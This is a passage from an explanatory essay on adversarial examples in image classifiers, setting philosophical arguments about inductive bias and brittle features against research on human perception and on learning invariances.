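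Quine's account also counts against the broad claim. If evolution gave people their sense of similarity, then a long series of encounters with the world helped to produce it, and no person put it into those encounters. Evolution needed a starting bias too, as Ebtekar and colleagues would point out, but that bias wasn't a human one. The narrow claim still holds, because animals learned from food, injury and moving about, and a collection of labelled photographs contains none of these.

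### No free lunch

The formal counterparts of Goodman's riddle are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds. There are four possibilities for which of the other two are tasty, all consistent with what the learner has tasted. Whatever it predicts, it is right about both kinds in one case, about one kind in two cases, and about neither in one case. Its average accuracy is therefore one half, the same as guessing by coin flip. This is true of every learner, including one that always predicts the opposite of what its experience suggests.

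This result depends on giving the four cases equal weight, which assumes that the six kinds already tasted have no bearing on the other two. If that were true, there would be nothing to learn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified this assumption. They defend a weaker claim that doesn't need it: for any procedure that goes from data alone to a conclusion, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such procedure does well. Each procedure therefore has a bias towards the situations that suit it.

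Ebtekar and colleagues show how hard it is to choose a bias on neutral grounds. Take the numbers from 0 to 18 again, and let them wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 19 counts as 0. A learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule "return x" fits these data. So does

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

because the product is zero for each of the three numbers. For the input 0, the first rule gives 0 and the second gives 9.

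The size of the family a rule belongs to depends on how the rules are grouped. A statistician might object to the second rule because there are 130,321 cubic rules on this clock and only 361 straight-line ones, so a cubic is more likely to fit three points by luck. But the second rule, multiplied out, is x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, and fixing its first two terms while letting the other two vary gives another family of exactly 361 rules that includes it. This family looks contrived, but mainly to someone who already prefers straight lines. Preferring rules with short descriptions runs into the same difficulty as the appeal to simplicity did with "grue", since the length of a description depends on the language.

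Needing assumptions does not make learning hopeless. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate hypotheses that someone chooses. Learning theory, they note, can then guarantee how well the method will do relative to that choice. Adversarial training fits this description, with the perturbation set Δ as a third input.

### Hidden factors in unlabelled pictures

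If labels are the problem, a large enough set of unlabelled pictures might reveal on its own the features that people use. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) examined a similar idea in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Researchers who study "disentanglement" want a network to recover the separate factors behind a picture, such as an object's size and brightness, so that changing one factor changes only one number in the network's description.

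Locatello and colleagues prove that, in general, pictures alone cannot make this possible. A simple case shows why. Suppose that size a and brightness b vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. Now define two new quantities,

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

The quantities u and v also vary independently, and each follows the same bell curve. Anyone who knows u and v can work out a and b, so the same pictures could have come from a process that first picks u and v. In that process, changing u alone alters both the size and the brightness of the object. The two processes give every picture exactly the same probability, so even an infinite collection of pictures could not show which one produced them. A method that separates a from b mixes up u and v, and vice versa. The theorem covers any independent factors with a smooth enough distribution (one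 with a density), and each set of factors has infinitely many rivals. Like "grue", u is an adequate way to describe the data, but one that no person would choose.

They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods at six strengths each, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. The seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick the good models without looking up the true factors.

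This gives the broad claim some support, because it concerns data with no labels at all, but less than it might seem. The theorem covers arbitrary processes, and Locatello and colleagues say that real ones may have a structure that a suitable bias could exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally recover the true factors. The theorem is also about separating factors, not robustness. A small change to a and b makes an equally small change to u and v, so a network could describe the world using u and v without being easier to fool.

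### Models that differ only off the test set

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the problem in working systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the models did not train on.

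D'Amour and colleagues trained the same system several times on the same data, changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed, which determines things like the network's starting parameters. They checked that the resulting models had practically the same accuracy on held-out data, then gave them stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one particular kind of behaviour. For an image classifier, these might be noisy versions of ordinary test pictures, or photographs collected in a different way. The models gave clearly different results on the stress tests in every area the researchers tried, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

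The spread between the models' scores is more informative than a low average. If the training data favored a flawed strategy, every model should learn it, and all the scores should fall by similar amounts. When the scores fall by different amounts, the data must have only partly determined how the models behave on the test, and the random seed determined the rest.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with what they call structural failures, in which the most accurate model has to use a misleading feature. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. D'Amour and colleagues classify the brittle features of Ilyas and colleagues as structural failures too. That fits the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, where the most accurate classifier is always brittle, but not the cats and dogs example,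 where a robust classifier and a brittle one were both 100% accurate.

On the surface, real networks look more like the structural case. Standard training produces brittle networks very regularly, and adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, so a lucky seed offers little protection. But networks that share a design and an optimiser also share an implicit bias, which could make them all brittle even if the labels favoured neither robust nor brittle networks. The brittleness probably comes from both the labels and the shared bias, and changing only the seed won't separate them.

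### Is the thesis trivial?

A critic can fairly say that the narrow claim was never in doubt. Goodman showed that evidence doesn't determine which of two rival predicates to use, Wolpert and others proved something similar for algorithms, and robust and brittle features are just one more pair of rivals. The critic is right as a matter of logic, and establishing the narrow claim didn't require neural networks.

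A network that classifies new pictures very well can get almost all of them wrong after changes that people can't see. These adversarial examples are evidence against a view that is consistent with every theorem above. On this view, a network needs some bias, but real-world photographs are so rich and varied that any bias good enough to classify new ones must be close to the human one. Nothing in Goodman or Wolpert counts against this view, and it was reasonable before 2013.

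Brittle features also arise in practice, while "grue" is a philosopher's invention that no known creature uses. Networks learn brittle features through ordinary training on ordinary pictures, and the relabelling experiment showed that a second network can classify real pictures with what it learns from those features.

Brittle features are also harder to rule out than "grue". In 2050 "green" and "grue" will start to give different predictions, and the first few emeralds examined that year will show which is right. A brittle feature will go on predicting the labels of new photographs, so another million of them would be further evidence for it. It disagrees with people only on pictures that someone has altered on purpose, and people decide that the answer for those pictures should have stayed the same.

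The disagreement can also be measured, using robust accuracy before and after adversarial training. Philosophers have no such measure of the gap between people who say "green" and people who say "grue". An engineer who tries to put a human preference into a network can therefore check whether the attempt has had any effect. A low score reveals a difference from human vision, but a perfect score would not show that the difference had gone, because Δ only roughly approximates what people can't see.

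### What the theorems leave open about natural pictures

The no-free-lunch theorem also doesn't prove that no data could lead a network to robust features. If it did, it would also prove that no data could lead a network to tell cats from dogs, which networks can do. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that the theorem is compatible with this success because a learning algorithm generalises well to the extent that its bias is aligned with the problems that actually occur in the world.

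The assumptions built into neural networks seem to match real data well. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that the theorem averages over randomly chosen labels, which are almost always impossible to compress. But they used trained networks to compress the real labels of CIFAR-10 into much less space than random labels would need. They also found that networks favour simple patterns well outside the field they were built for. Image networks generalised on tables of airline delays and advertising clicks that the researchers had rearranged into pictures, and even language models with random, untrained parameters preferred simple sequences of numbers.

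Goldblum and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. A learner can fail at a whole problem, which is what the no-free-lunch theorems are about, or it can learn the problem and still fail on adversarial inputs, as image classifiers do.

A preference for simple rules isn't enough to keep a learner from choosing a brittle one. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, "take the sign of the first measurement" and "take the sign of the average of all the others" are both very short programs. The second is brittle but makes fewer errors on unaltered inputs, so a learner that favors short, accurate rules will choose it.

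However, real pictures have structure that this example lacks, because they show solid objects that keep their shape while the light, angle and background change. A network with a general preference for simplicity, trained on data in which all of these vary, might learn the features people use. These theorems don't rule that out, because they assume nothing about what the pictures show.

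## Are the brittle features real, and can people perceive them?

Brittle features are real in the sense the argument needs, because a network can learn them and use them to label new photographs correctly. Calling them imperceptible is less accurate, because people respond very slightly to the changes that fool networks, even when no pixel's value shifts by more than 1% of its range. These changes rarely alter what people think a picture shows.

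Ilyas and colleagues call the features "highly predictive, yet brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". Incomprehensibility follows from brittleness only if people can't perceive the changes in Δ. Other researchers have since questioned whether the features are real, and psychologists have tested whether people can perceive them.

### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn

An ordinary attack often adds something to a picture that really does go with the target class. Nakkiran gives the example of turning a dog into a plane. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so the attack may make the picture bluer. To avoid this, he trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for changes that minimise

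loss(attacked network, target class) + average loss(ten other networks, true class).

A change that added real plane features would also sway the other ten networks, so the second term penalises it. The remaining changes exploit something specific to the network under attack.

When each pixel could change by at most 8 of 255 levels, these changes fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, about as often as an ordinary attack. But they pushed a newly trained network to the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, and the new model learned nothing useful from the changes. It classified only 2.5% of real test pictures correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label that the visible picture would suggest.

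Nakkiran also showed that a network can become brittle on data with no brittle patterns worth learning. Each picture is all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. To fit a mislabelled white picture among correctly labelled ones, a network has to change its answer sharply between nearly identical pictures. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

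Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the dataset alone produces them. They also see support for their view in Nakkiran's results. Ordinary adversarial examples fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learns something about real pictures. Nakkiran's examples have neither effect, as one would expect if shared features explain both. His results don't contradict the narrow claim, which allows for adversarial examples that don't use brittle features. But they do limit how much of a given network's brittleness the claim can explain.

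His objection to the definition of a brittle feature is more awkward. For any robust feature, one can define a second that equals it on every natural picture but has the opposite sign on slightly altered pictures that never occur naturally. The second feature predicts the labels just as well but is brittle. Every dataset therefore has brittle features for the narrow claim to apply to, but for a trivial reason. The relabelling experiment tested what networks actually learn, so it matters more than the definition.

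Gabriel Goh, one of the researchers who reproduced that experiment, pointed out that a feature can also count as both predictive and brittle just because it mixes a robust, predictive part with a brittle, useless one. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the fixed-target data rule this out as an explanation of their result. If the attacks had reversed only the useless parts, the new model would have failed on the real test pictures, but it did much better than chance.

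Another commentator, Eric Wallace, argued that the new model was just learning what the first model had learned, a process researchers call distillation. Engstrom and colleagues largely agree, but point out that the new model could do well on real pictures only if what it learned helped classify them.

### Useful for one kind of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a feature can predict labels without being real. An attacker can plant a meaningless mark in the training pictures of one class, and a network will learn to rely on it because it predicts the label, even though it isn't a feature of the object. In their view, a truly useful feature should help a network whatever task it trains on.

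To test whether brittle features are real, researchers made two new versions of CIFAR-10. For each picture, they adjusted a starting image until a trained network's internal representation of it matched that of the original. With an ordinary network, this produces images that contain mainly brittle features and look like noise. With an adversarially trained network, it produces images that contain mainly robust features and that people can often recognise.

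They then trained networks on each version in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three use no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to match altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in missing patches, and in diffusion, it removes added noise. To measure how much each network had learned about the classes, they fitted a simple linear classifier to its internal representation and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on the original pictures. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the brittle version, although the two versions are about equally useful for ordinary training with labels (0.854 and 0.823, based on the original experiments).

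Attacks followed the same pattern. Adversarial examples made for one network trained on labelled data fooled other such networks with quite different designs, but they rarely fooled networks of the same design trained on a different task.

Li and colleagues also extracted brittle features from networks trained in the other three ways, and these didn't carry over either. So the poor transfer isn't just a result of taking the features from a network trained on labelled data. Each kind of training seems to have its own shortcuts. The story of the planet Erm is therefore a little misleading, since it suggests a single set of patterns that human eyes happen to miss. The finding doesn't undermine the narrow claim, which is about training on labelled examples, the one setting in which the brittle features did well.

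### Features that share space

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that adversarial examples arise from how networks store features. A network with 20 units in a layer could give each of 20 features its own direction, at right angles to the others. If most features are absent from most pictures, the network can do better by storing perhaps 50 features in slightly overlapping directions, which is called superposition. On an ordinary picture only a few features are active, so the overlaps cause small errors that the network can learn to ignore.

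An attacker can make small errors add up. Suppose the direction for "wing" overlaps by 0.1 with each of the directions for 50 other features. Raising one of those features by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the network's reading for "wing", but raising all 50 adds 0.25. The change would look like noise to a person because the 50 features have nothing in common except their overlap with "wing". The attacker can do the same at each layer.

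Gorton and Lewis first tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often the features were active. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped when the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features a network stored. In one pair of networks they compared in detail, the overlaps between features in the ordinary network averaged about twice those in the robust one.

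Nobody can measure superposition directly in real networks, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to reconstruct another network's activity using only a few features at a time. They took a larger reconstruction error as a sign of more superposition. The error was smaller for ResNet-18s that had received stronger adversarial training. A strong attack increased the average number of active features at the last stage of the network to about 351, compared with 126 for unaltered pictures.

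The evidence from real networks is weaker than the evidence from toy ones. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't change the amount of superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changes. The autoencoder result also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because a network that has lost its brittle features has fewer features to describe.

If superposition were the main cause, it would change the argument more than bugs or shortcuts do, because a network could use only features that are robust on their own and still be easy to fool. Gorton and Lewis say the relabelling experiment works because the changes contain mixtures of patterns that activate useful parts of the network. On this view, training lacks a preference for one way of storing features over another.

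The narrow claim would still hold, though. A feature is any function of the input, so the network's reading for "wing", with its overlaps, is also a brittle feature. Removing overlaps that only an attacker exploits would do little to reduce the average loss on ordinary pictures.

### Predictive artefacts

Buckner thinks the debate about bugs and features leaves out a third possibility. Some brittle features may be artefacts, meaning regular patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. His example is the Doppler effect. The horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch, and a naive listener might conclude that the horn has changed. The drop carries information, so it isn't random noise, but it isn't a property of the horn either. Weather forecasters use the same effect to measure speed.

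He contrasts artefacts with real patterns that human senses can't detect. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three, and can see contrasts in a bird's plumage that people can't. A brittle feature could be a real pattern, like those in the plumage, or an artefact, like the horn, and it could predict labels in either case.

Buckner suggests testing whether the brittle features are real by applying many different methods to the same data and seeing which features keep turning up. Li and colleagues' experiments come close to such a test. Their results suggest that the brittle features may be artefacts of training on labels, but not of one network design, because attacks carry over between designs.

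The narrow claim applies to artefacts as well as to other features that predict the label, since both reduce the loss. The difference between them matters more when deciding what to do about brittle features. If some brittle features are like the Doppler effect, a scientist who understood their origin might want to keep them, and a training method that removed every brittle feature would lose useful information.

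### Brief glimpses and forced guesses

Researchers first tested whether people perceive these features by giving them very little time to look. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns. Participants then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The researchers had altered some pictures to fool ten networks at once, with the networks' input blurred to imitate the human eye. Pixel values changed by up to 32 out of 255, which people could easily notice.

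Participants made more mistakes on the altered pictures. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on them than on clean pictures. Any disturbance might lower accuracy, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested pictures with the same changes added upside down, which almost never fooled networks. People were less accurate when the changes were the right way up than when they were upside down, although the difference was only borderline for spiders and snakes.

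In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the attacker's class more than half the time for all three pairs of answers, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see. With unlimited time, however, people generally classified the altered pictures correctly.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people as long as they liked and, in most of the eight experiments, asked them to guess which label a machine had given to an image. Many of the images were abstract patterns that networks confidently label as objects, such as an orange-yellow blob labelled "bagel". When the choice was between the machine's label and a random one, 98% of participants did better than chance. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% did.

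These percentages count people, not correct guesses. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that blindfolded people would score about 45% on the same measure in the 48-label test. They recalculated the results as average agreement with the machine:

| What participants saw | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
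| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, all labels (guessing the machine's label) | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images resembling television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
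| 3D objects with an altered texture | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

People did better than chance throughout, but none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on at least half of the images.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested how people chose labels. The network had labelled one image, a fluorescent orange curve, a "volcano". The researchers offered participants "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, which also fit a glowing curve. Across ten images with alternatives like these, participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. People had mostly been ruling out labels that didn't match the colour or rough shape, while the network had picked "volcano" from 1,000 classes with over 99% confidence. When the researchers generated new static-like images, agreement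 fell to chance.

In most of these images, the pattern or alteration is plain to see, so they aren't adversarial examples in the sense that matters for the argument. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher the classic kind, in which tiny changes to every pixel lead a model to label a panda a "gibbon". They attribute this to the limits of human eyesight. Some of these changes are too small to alter any pixel as a monitor displays it, so they can't reveal much about how people classify what they do see.

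They also point out that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing, since a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier must pick a label, so it can't make this distinction.

### Small changes with unlimited time

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested much smaller changes with no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and, for example, chose which version of an omelette looked more like a cat. Since both versions showed the same omelette, participants couldn't choose based on what the photograph showed, so even a slight influence from the changes could show up in their choices.

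In the most informative of these experiments, with 389 participants, the researchers altered one version towards one class and the other version towards a different class, neither of which was the true one. They asked about each class in separate blocks. People's choices shifted with the question, in the direction that the networks predicted. A preference for the sharper or less distorted version can't explain this shift, because people would then have chosen the same version whichever class they were asked about.

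The effect was reliable but small. Participants' choices differed from chance by about 5 to 7 percentage points, averaged over changes of 2 to 16 pixel levels. With changes of at most 2 levels, they chose the version that the attack favoured 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. If people guess whenever they perceive no difference, the change influenced about 4% of their choices, compared with about 71% for the network. Some participants were probably not paying attention, which would pull the human result towards chance, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

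These changes are similar in size to the ones that make networks misclassify pictures. The change that made a network label the pig an "airliner" was about 1.3 levels per pixel. So people respond to changes of roughly that size, at least when the experiment removes every other reason to prefer one answer. When they only had to classify a single altered picture, they made few errors even with changes of 16 levels.

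Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistics of natural images. That seems right, but their attacks targeted several networks at once, which favours features the networks share. Brittle features that only one network or one kind of training uses may not affect people. Participants preferred changes made with self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of a picture directly, to changes made with convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods. The self-attention changes followed object edges more closely.

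### Visible patterns inside the changes

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked for recognisable content in the changes themselves. They suspected that noise hides this content and differs from one network to the next, so for each of 200 photographs they averaged 2,700 changes made with 270 networks. They then amplified the average to make it visible and showed it to people without the photograph. Participants picked the photograph's class from a list of 20 about 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

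The faint outlines of frogs and sharks in the averages were outlines of the object already in the photograph, with light and dark reversed. These attacks only had to make the network misclassify the image, and they worked partly by reducing the object's contrast. The result shows that networks rely on some of the same shapes as people, but not that people can see a "cat" pattern in an altered dog. Menn and colleagues report that attacks aimed at a particular class tend to add features of that class, but the 80.7% figure doesn't come from those attacks.

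Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many brittle features respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Brittle and robust features would then be entangled, because the same part of the picture activates both. Alternatively, brittle features could respond to quirks of the dataset unrelated to these patterns.

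To decide between these, they trained classifiers on relabelled adversarial examples, so that the classifiers would learn mainly brittle features. They then tested the classifiers on pictures rebuilt to contain only the features of an adversarially trained network. If the brittle features were separate quirks, the classifiers should have done no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, a classifier trained with random wrong labels scored 21% to 23% on most of the rebuilt test sets. A classifier trained with fixed wrong labels, which make the visible features misleading, scored 11% to 14%.

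That supports entanglement only weakly, because the fixed-label scores are barely above chance. The rebuilt pictures may also contain some brittle features of their own. Li and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on pictures rebuilt this way, and the classifiers got only about 12% of test pictures right under a strong attack.

If Springer and colleagues are right, a brittle feature can be part of something people see and use every day. This doesn't change the narrow claim, because the labels still don't indicate whether a network should rely on the whole face or on a few pixels of whisker. But the human preference would then be partly for large patterns over small ones, and less for one kind of pattern over another.

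### Detecting a change and using it to classify

Only the smallest changes, such as those too small for a monitor to display, are literally imperceptible. Slightly larger ones can slightly influence people's answers when they are forced to choose, and changes of 32 levels are plainly noticeable. But across this whole range, people with enough time nearly always give the same answer as before, while networks usually don't. "Unused" is the more accurate term, because people can detect many of these changes but give them almost no weight when they decide what a picture shows.

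This means the argument's fourth premise, that people choose Δ to match what they cannot see, needs a small correction. In practice, Δ often includes changes that people can see but consider irrelevant. People therefore can't choose Δ from measurements of eyesight alone. They also have to judge which changes should matter.

People and networks therefore differ partly in degree. Both respond to some of the same subtle patterns, but people give them very little weight. Removing a network's sensitivity to small changes doesn't make it weight these patterns as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) found that even adversarially trained networks disagreed with people about pictures that people largely agreed on.

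## Can more data, or different data, supply the missing preference?

Different data can supply part of the missing preference. In most known methods, though, a person first chose a distance, a list of transformations or a filter, and the data supplied only the rest. The clearest exception is training on unlabelled pictures, which can push a network towards using shape instead of texture. These results bear on the broad claim that no training data can supply the preference unless people have put it there, but not on the narrow claim.

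### More of the same photographs

The simplest remedy would be to collect more labelled photographs. Ilyas and colleagues discuss a theoretical model by Ludwig Schmidt and others in which this works. The data form two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows with √d. With few examples, the learned weights contain a small error in every dimension. The errors mostly cancel out on natural inputs, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once. More examples shrink these errors, and in this model the most accurate classifier is also robust.

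Estimation mistakes can't explain all real brittleness. If adversarial changes only exploited such mistakes, the new network in the relabelling experiment could not have learned to recognise real cats from them. More examples also wouldn't help in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues.

Real photographs may be less difficult than that construction. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far each picture in four collections is from the nearest picture of another class. They defined distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

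| Collection | Smallest gap from test to training pictures | Smallest gap between training pictures | Usual limit on an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The gap is at least three times the usual limit in every dataset, excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

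Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can then be both perfectly accurate and robust. Their classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible picture of each class and returns the class with the smallest distance. A CIFAR-10 picture of a cat is at distance zero from the cat class and at least 0.212 from every other class. If an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.1, the picture is still within 0.1 of the cat class and at least 0.112 from any other, so the classifier still returns "cat".

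The proof shows that such a classifier exists, not that training will find it. The classifier needs access to every possible cat, while a training set contains only a few thousand. Many other classifiers fit the same pictures, and D'Amour and colleagues found that equally accurate networks can behave very differently. Yang and colleagues leave open how to train a network that achieves both goals. The most robust networks in their experiments did much better on training pictures than on test pictures. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed that difference for some methods.

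Someone also had to choose the distance. Once it is fixed, the labelled pictures limit how large the perturbation set Δ can be, because it must not turn a cat into a dog. But they don't determine which distance to use. The same pictures could be just as well separated under a distance that gave great weight to fine, predictive patterns, and the matching "robust" classifier would rely on those patterns.

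### Letting the data choose an invariance

Engineers often teach a network an invariance by adding altered copies of the training pictures, such as rotated ones, under the same labels. This method, called data augmentation, only works if someone knows which alterations leave the label unchanged. *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood* (2018) calls this human input undesirable, "akin to hand-crafting features", and proposes learning the invariances from the data instead.

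The marginal likelihood is the probability that a learner gives to the observed labels before fitting them, averaged over all the rules it allows. For example, two photographs and their mirror images can be labelled "cat" or "dog" in 16 ways, so a learner that treats all 16 as equally likely gives the observed labels a probability of 1/16. A learner that requires mirror images to share a label allows only four of these, and gives the observed labels a probability of 1/4 if they are among the four. The evidence then favours the second learner by four to one, although both can fit the labels perfectly.

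This goes beyond standard training, which doesn't favor either learner. But it needs data that bear on the invariance. If the collection had contained only the two original photographs, both learners would have given the labels a probability of 1/4. Someone also has to propose mirror-image invariance as a candidate.

*Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a similar method for ordinary networks, called Augerino, which it describes as learning symmetries "from training data alone". As *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) explains, the network receives several randomly transformed copies of each picture, for example rotated by an angle between −θ and θ, and averages its answers. Training adjusts θ along with the network's weights. A wider range helps the network on new pictures but doesn't lower its training loss, so minimizing the loss alone doesn't favor a larger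 θ. Augerino therefore adds a reward for wider ranges. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) applied the method to ImageNet with six such ranges and one setting for the strength of the reward.

The method works well on some problems. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) tested Augerino and a newer method, AugNet, on pictures whose labels stay the same under rotations of up to 45 degrees either way. Both found the 45-degree limit. AugNet could choose from five transformations: horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, and two kinds of shear. When the researchers replaced its reward with Augerino's, AugNet failed to find the limit.

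The data therefore determine how much of each transformation to allow, but a designer chooses the list of transformations and the reward for allowing more of them. Suppose the designer adds "the worst change of up to ε in every pixel" to the list. Wherever brittle features improve accuracy, a larger ε lowers it, so fitting the labels pushes ε towards zero while the reward pushes it up. The network's robustness then depends on how large a reward the designer has set.

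Some later methods don't need a menu of transformations. *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) describes several that infer the transformations, either during training or from a trained network. They look for symmetry groups, families in which one transformation followed by another always gives a member of the same family. For example, two rotations in a row make a rotation. Tiny pixel changes don't form such a family, because many in a row can add up to a large change. If every picture had to keep its label whenever each pixel changed by up to 0.01, 100 such changes in a row could turn any cat into any dog, so all pictures would need the same label. Robustness to small changes can only hold near natural pictures, so a method that looks for groups will not discover it.

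Even when people supply the transformed copies, the network's own bias affects how much it learns from them. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) found that transformers, the design behind most current large models, learned angle-preserving transformations efficiently but needed far more copies to learn others, such as general stretching and shearing in three dimensions. A network that learned two symmetries efficiently on their own didn't necessarily learn their combination as efficiently.

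### Labels from several environments

Another idea is to record each example's source as well as its class. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, which uses differences between sources, or "environments", to reject misleading features. In their best-known test, which uses coloured digits, a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time in both training environments, while its colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Colour is right 85% of the time in the combined data, so standard training relies mainly on colour. The network then fails in a third environment where colour usually points to the wrong label.

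Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that have the same best classifier in every environment. Colour fails this test because it predicts a digit's label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Shape is equally reliable in both, so the method can choose it even though it is less predictive than colour, which standard training on the combined data would not do. But people had to divide the data into environments and supply the assumption that a trustworthy feature is equally reliable in all of them.

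In 2020, Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, even in a simple linear setting, the method can fail to reject misleading features unless there are more environments than such features. The same year, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many methods of this type on standard image datasets and found that none clearly beat carefully tuned standard training.

Several environments could expose some brittle features, such as any that depend on the type of camera or on how a file was compressed. The more basic problem is that a brittle feature passes the test if it predicts the label equally well in every natural environment. To expose it, someone would have to add an environment of altered pictures, and so would have to choose Δ.

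### Pictures filtered through a robust network

In one case, changing only the data made standard training produce a fairly robust network. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the pictures in CIFAR-10 so that they contained mainly robust features. They started each new picture from an unrelated picture or from random noise, and gave it the label of the picture it replaced. They then trained new networks on this "robustified" dataset in the standard way and tested them on ordinary pictures. As a control, they also rebuilt the pictures with a standard network.

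| Training method and pictures | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Standard, rebuilt with a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Standard, robustified, starting from other pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robustified, starting from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
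| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The control makes it unlikely that rebuilding the pictures alone produces the robustness. The robustness held up against attacks of up to 2,500 steps in tests by Ilyas and colleagues, but less well against the strong attack that Li and colleagues used.

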